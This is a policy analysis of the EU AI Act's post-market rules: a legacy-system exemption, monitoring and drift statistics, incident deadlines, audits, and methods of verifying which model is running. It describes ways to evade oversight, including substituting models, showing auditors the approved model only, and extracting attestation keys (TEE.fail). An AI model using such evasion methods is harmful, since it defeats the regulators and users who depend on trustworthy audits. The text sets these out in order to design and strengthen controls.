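The Act also doesn't define "significant changes" in design. A recital of the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", but the definition of that term doesn't work for older systems. It depends on whether the change was foreseen in the initial conformity assessment, and older systems never had one, so read literally, every change to them is unforeseen. It is also hard to say whether a change affects compliance with requirements that the system has never had to meet.

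The recital to the amendment doesn't help much. It lets providers continue selling as long as the design "remains unchanged", but then says that only a "significant" change ends the exemption. Correcting a spelling mistake is a change, but surely not a significant one. Providers have to guess whether changes larger than that, but smaller than a new base model, are significant.

The exemption gives providers a reason to leave faults alone. Suppose the CV firm released its original tool in 2027, before it removed dates from CVs and added the human review. Those two changes would prevent 400 wrongful rejections a year. But if an authority considered them a significant change to the design, the firm would have to comply with the whole Act, including the costly requirement for a quality management system. If the firm left the tool alone, it would save that money and could keep selling the tool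 lawfully under the AI Act, though employers might still face claims under equality law.

Competition will weaken this incentive, because employers won't buy an outdated tool forever. Suppliers will also weaken it, because when the laboratory retires the model the tool runs on, the firm has to switch to another, which is hard to call an insignificant change. The exemption will therefore probably last longest for systems whose makers hold their own weights, such as the face-identification system. These systems can stay in use for years without being improved.

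Medical-device law had the same problem, because devices certified under its old rules kept their transitional status only while their design didn't change significantly. The guidance on those devices has a flowchart with examples of software changes, and it generally doesn't treat a correction as significant if an authority has assessed and accepted it. Schnurr recommends this guidance as a model for defining substantial modification, but it fits Article 111(2) even better. If the Commission adopted the same rule for AI, the CV firm could repair its tool without losing the exemption, and an authority would at least learn that the tool had needed repair.

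## How is a system checked once it is in use?

An AI system can start making more mistakes even if nobody changes it, because the people and situations it deals with change. A CV-screening tool tested in a year of full employment may do worse in a recession, when experienced workers apply for junior jobs. The AI Act therefore requires providers to monitor their systems after release, report serious incidents and correct faults. Notified bodies also audit the providers whose systems they have certified.

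### The provider's monitoring plan

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout the system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources and must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

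The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before release. The CV firm's plan might compare rejection rates by age group every month and have recruiters re-examine 200 rejected applications every quarter. The recruiters' review is necessary because rejected applicants never get the chance to show that the tool was wrong, and only people who know the job can tell which rejections were mistakes.

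The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for these plans. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation. Providers of listed uses will then have three months to apply the guidance before their rules begin. Because the template is voluntary, authorities will also find it harder to compare the plans of similar tools.

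Systems used by police and systems already on the market will get less monitoring. Providers don't have to collect sensitive operational data from police forces, so the maker of the face-identification system may never learn how many of its matches led to a wrongful arrest. Systems already on the market are exempt from the whole Act, including monitoring and incident reports, until their design changes significantly.

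### Has the rejection rate really changed?

Drift is a gradual change in a system's inputs or results. Suppose the CV tool normally rejects 60% of applications for shop jobs, but rejected 63% of the latest 2,000, or 1,260 instead of the expected 1,200. The firm wants to know whether chance could explain the difference.

If the true rate is still 60%, the rate in a random batch of 2,000 varies with a standard error of:

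√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

The rise of 3 points is 2.74 times the standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 0.6% of the time, so the rise is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

This treats the 60% as exactly known. If the firm estimated it from earlier applications, that estimate has an error of its own, and the standard error becomes:

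√(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the rejection rate in both batches combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the batches.

| Basis for the 60% | Standard error | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly known rate | 1.10 points | 0.6% |
| 20,000 earlier applications | 1.15 points | 0.9% |
| 2,000 earlier applications | 1.54 points | 5.1% |

A firm that compares each batch only with the one before it would narrowly miss the change. The larger baseline is clearly better, and the firm should fix it at the time of the assessment.

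More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If a firm tests ten batches a year at a 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A 1% level reduces this to about 10%, but the firm would then detect a real rise of 3 points in only about half of the batches.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the tool is at fault. One vacancy that attracted 150 unsuitable applicants, all rightly rejected, could raise the rate from 60% to 63%. A problem that raises no alarm is more worrying. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 applicants are 50 or over, their rejection rate rises to 68%, and the rate for younger applicants falls to 58%. The overall rate is still 60%, so a firm that monitors only the total would miss the change, even though the rise for the older group is more than three standard errors.

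The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of group. One common measure is the population stability index, which compares the shares of cases in each category before and after:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 means stability and one above 0.25 means major drift. When the rejection rate rises from 60% to 63%, the index is 0.004. The rate would have to reach about 80% before the index passed 0.20, the alarm limit in one of ETSI's examples. A provider that relied on the index to monitor rejections could therefore report "stable" for years while the rate rose. The index is useful for detecting a change in the kind of people who apply, which is closer to how ETSI uses it.

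### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report it to the authority of the country where it happened, or to the AI Office if that office supervises the system. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines:

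| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are the latest a report may be made. The provider must normally report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. It may send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

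The deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. That day is easy to identify when a surgical robot injures a patient, but much harder to identify when the CV tool's rejection rate for older applicants gradually rises. The rise is a serious incident only if it breaches equality law, and a court might need years to decide that. If the tool has harmed applicants in several countries, the incident may count as a widespread infringement, which has a two-day limit. It is sensible for the firm to report once it has good evidence of an unexplained age gap, without waiting for a legal opinion.

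The Commission was supposed to clarify such questions by 2 August 2025, but it published its draft guidance almost eight weeks late, on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious-incident reports as an early-warning system that should help authorities find harmful patterns, and as a way to hold providers accountable. Early warning also requires reports of doubtful cases, which is another reason to report before the law is settled.

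After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. It doesn't need their permission, so it can make urgent repairs, but it should keep a copy of the faulty version. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body.

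Under the AI Act, makers of medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires them to report injuries. A diagnostic system that misses more tumours in one ethnic group could therefore lead to reports under both laws.

Even if no incident has occurred, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and inform the deployers. If the provider does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system under the European Commission's *Article 79*. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority can also demand measures against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

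### Audits and certificates

The notified body also audits the maker of the face-identification system periodically, to check that it follows its approved quality management procedures. Annex VII sets no interval for these audits. The body gives the maker a report after each one, but it can choose whether to test the system again. An auditor could therefore visit every year, confirm that the maker follows its procedures, and never learn that the system had begun to miss more faces.

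The 2026 amendment applies the same audits to high-risk AI in regulated products, but its drafting appears to leave a gap. The optional tests cover only systems with a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which is not issued under the product procedure. So assessors of medical devices will probably have to rely on device law for the power to retest.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates to five years for regulated products and four years for biometric systems. Any supplement for a later change expires with the certificate, even if the notified body issued it only a month before. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the provider can appeal. For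 example, if the face-identification system became unreliable only at night, restricting it to daylight footage would protect the public while the provider retrained it.

### Is the system still running the assessed model?

All these checks depend on the model in use being the one the assessor approved. A provider might replace it with a cheaper one, or a supplier might do so without telling the provider. Annex VII requires the certificate to contain the information needed to control the system in use, where applicable, but doesn't specify a method. The four main techniques suit different situations.

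The notified body can record the hash of the approved weights file and later compare it with the hash of the file in use. At a reading speed of one gigabyte per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes under two and a half minutes. The provider can also sign a record that links each version number to its hash, so that nobody can change the record unnoticed. This works well for copies of the face-identification system on customers' computers. It proves less when the system runs on a remote server, because the provider could show the auditor the approved file and run another. Repackaging the file also changes its hash, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model is different.

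**Hardware attestation.** Some processors contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer. When the machine starts, the processor measures the software it loads and signs the result with this key. The software can add a hash of the model's weights. An outsider can then confirm that a genuine processor loaded the approved model. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processor slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and barely slowed large models.

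Attestation can be defeated by someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract the keys that sign attestations. The attacker has to open the machine, which stops most criminals but not an audited company that owns the machine. Attestation is much more convincing when an independent data centre runs the machines.

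An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model can send the same inputs to the copy and to the system in use, then compare the answers. Suppose the system is running a substitute model that changes the shortlist decision for 2% of CVs, and neither model's answers vary at random. By the rule of three, the auditor needs about 150 CVs (3 ÷ 0.02) for a 95% chance of finding at least one difference.

When answers do vary, the auditor has to compare their distributions. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a test that detected various alterations to language models with a median success rate of 77.4%, using about ten answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. A difference may be harmless, since rounding the weights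 to save memory can cause one, but the result shows that substitution, or at least alteration, is a practical concern.

A dishonest provider could recognise the auditor and serve the approved model only to that account. EU market surveillance law lets authorities counter this by acquiring samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely. For example, an official could subscribe to the CV tool as an ordinary employer.

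A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check which model produced an answer without seeing the model's weights or trusting the provider's machines. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that input. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, reports that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes under 15 minutes to compute and is smaller than 200 kilobytes. Each proof covers one pass through the model, and a model needs a pass for every word fragment it writes.

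If the CV tool produced each score in a single pass, proving the scores for all 50,000 applications a year at 15 minutes each would take 12,500 hours, or more than a year on one machine. Proving 500 would take about five days. The auditor could choose those 500 at random after the provider had committed to all the scores, so the provider couldn't know in advance which ones would be checked. Newer methods are probably faster, but the larger models that many providers rent for their tools would take longer to prove.

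For the face-identification system, a hash and an occasional surprise check should be enough. The CV firm has no trusted copy of the laboratory's model, so it can only compare the system's current answers with those it saved during the assessment. That comparison takes little effort and would catch most careless substitutions. Attestation or proofs would need the laboratory's cooperation, which the firm should try to secure in its written agreement.

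### Auditing continuously

Periodic audits leave long gaps, typically six to twelve months according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*. Nannini and colleagues object that both of the Act's assessment procedures are carried out at one point in time, although the system's behaviour may drift afterwards.

ETSI, one of the three official European standards bodies, published a specification for an alternative in January 2026. The provider translates each legal requirement into a measurement with a limit. Software then collects the data, compares them with the limits and updates the system's compliance status. This check runs on a schedule, when the provider installs an update, or when something unusual happens, such as a sudden drop in accuracy. The provider can use the results for its own assessment or send them to an outside assessor through a secure connection.

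In one of ETSI's worked examples, a company forecasts demand for an online shop and compares current sales data with its training data every day. The stability index has exceeded its limit of 0.20 for three days in a row and now stands at 0.27. The report lists the system as temporarily non-compliant, and the company has eight days to retrain it. In another example, a customer support assistant passes because only 0.3% of its outputs and log entries contain personal data, below the 0.5% limit chosen by the company's own engineers. Neither use appears to be high-risk under the AI Act, so the examples are of little help in setting limits for discrimination.

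Measuring more often also doesn't solve the problem of small groups. The CV tool handles about 38 qualified applicants aged 50 or over each week. With a wrongful-rejection rate of 8%, the margin of error for 38 people is nearly 9 percentage points, so a weekly check would usually miss a rise to 14%. Knoblauch, one of the method's developers, concedes in the presentation *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* that some of the assessment remains manual, the choice of measurements can be subjective, and some aspects of quality can't be measured.

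*Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept for continuous auditing on a system that answers questions about medical images. It used part of a questionnaire written for medical-device assessors. A test on one system can show that the software works, but a comparison on systems in ordinary use is needed to find out whether continuous auditing finds faults sooner than a good periodic audit.

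*Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) proposes a declaration of conformity that software updates continuously, and ETSI describes a "living certificate" that a certification body's computers could renew or revoke automatically. Automatic revocation would be hard to reconcile with Article 44, which requires a proportionate decision, with reasons, and normally a chance to correct the fault first. An automatic warning to the notified body would fit the law and bring most of the benefit. ETSI acknowledges that the Act doesn't require continuous auditing, and its specification isn't a harmonised standard.

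Under ETSI's scheme, the provider still chooses the measurements, runs the software and supplies the evidence. An outside assessor who receives new figures every day is better informed than one who visits once a year, but only about what the provider chose to measure.

### Will providers report their own failures?

A provider that monitors its system carefully will find more incidents than a careless competitor and so look less safe. Each incident it finds can also lead to an investigation, a recall or a lawsuit. An early analysis of the Act, *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), called for stronger safeguards where assessment relies on providers' internal checks.

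Medical devices show how incomplete and late reporting can be. In 1986, the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990. A 2025 study in the *BMJ* by Everhart and colleagues found that, of more than four million reports manufacturers sent to the FDA from 2019 to 2022, about 71% arrived within the required 30 days and 9% took more than six months.

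Faults in hiring software will probably be harder to detect than faults in medical implants. A patient with a failed implant goes to a doctor, who may recognise the cause, but a rejected applicant has no such help.

Authorities have strong legal powers to investigate, but they have to know where to look, and Article 72 does not require providers to send in their monitoring results routinely. Authorities can demand documents and data and inspect a provider's premises unannounced. The AI Office can seal business records, order a company to keep data it would otherwise delete, and impose a penalty for each day of delay. The daily penalty could reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €50,000 for a company with an annual turnover of €365 million.

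Deployers' reports offer a partial check on providers' reporting, because deployers must also tell the authority about serious incidents they identify. Suppose providers report 50 incidents, deployers report 40, and 20 appear in both sets. Providers have then reported half of the incidents that deployers reported. If providers report the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 100, and the authority has received reports of 70. The true total is probably higher, because deployers must also inform the provider, which makes the two sets overlap more than they would by chance.

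It would help more if the Commission used its template to ask providers for the same few figures every quarter, such as rejection rates by age group and the number of complaints. Authorities could request these figures from every provider of hiring software. Providers already have to collect such data, so the extra cost would be small. An authority could then inspect the tools with unusual figures, including those whose providers never seem to find anything wrong.
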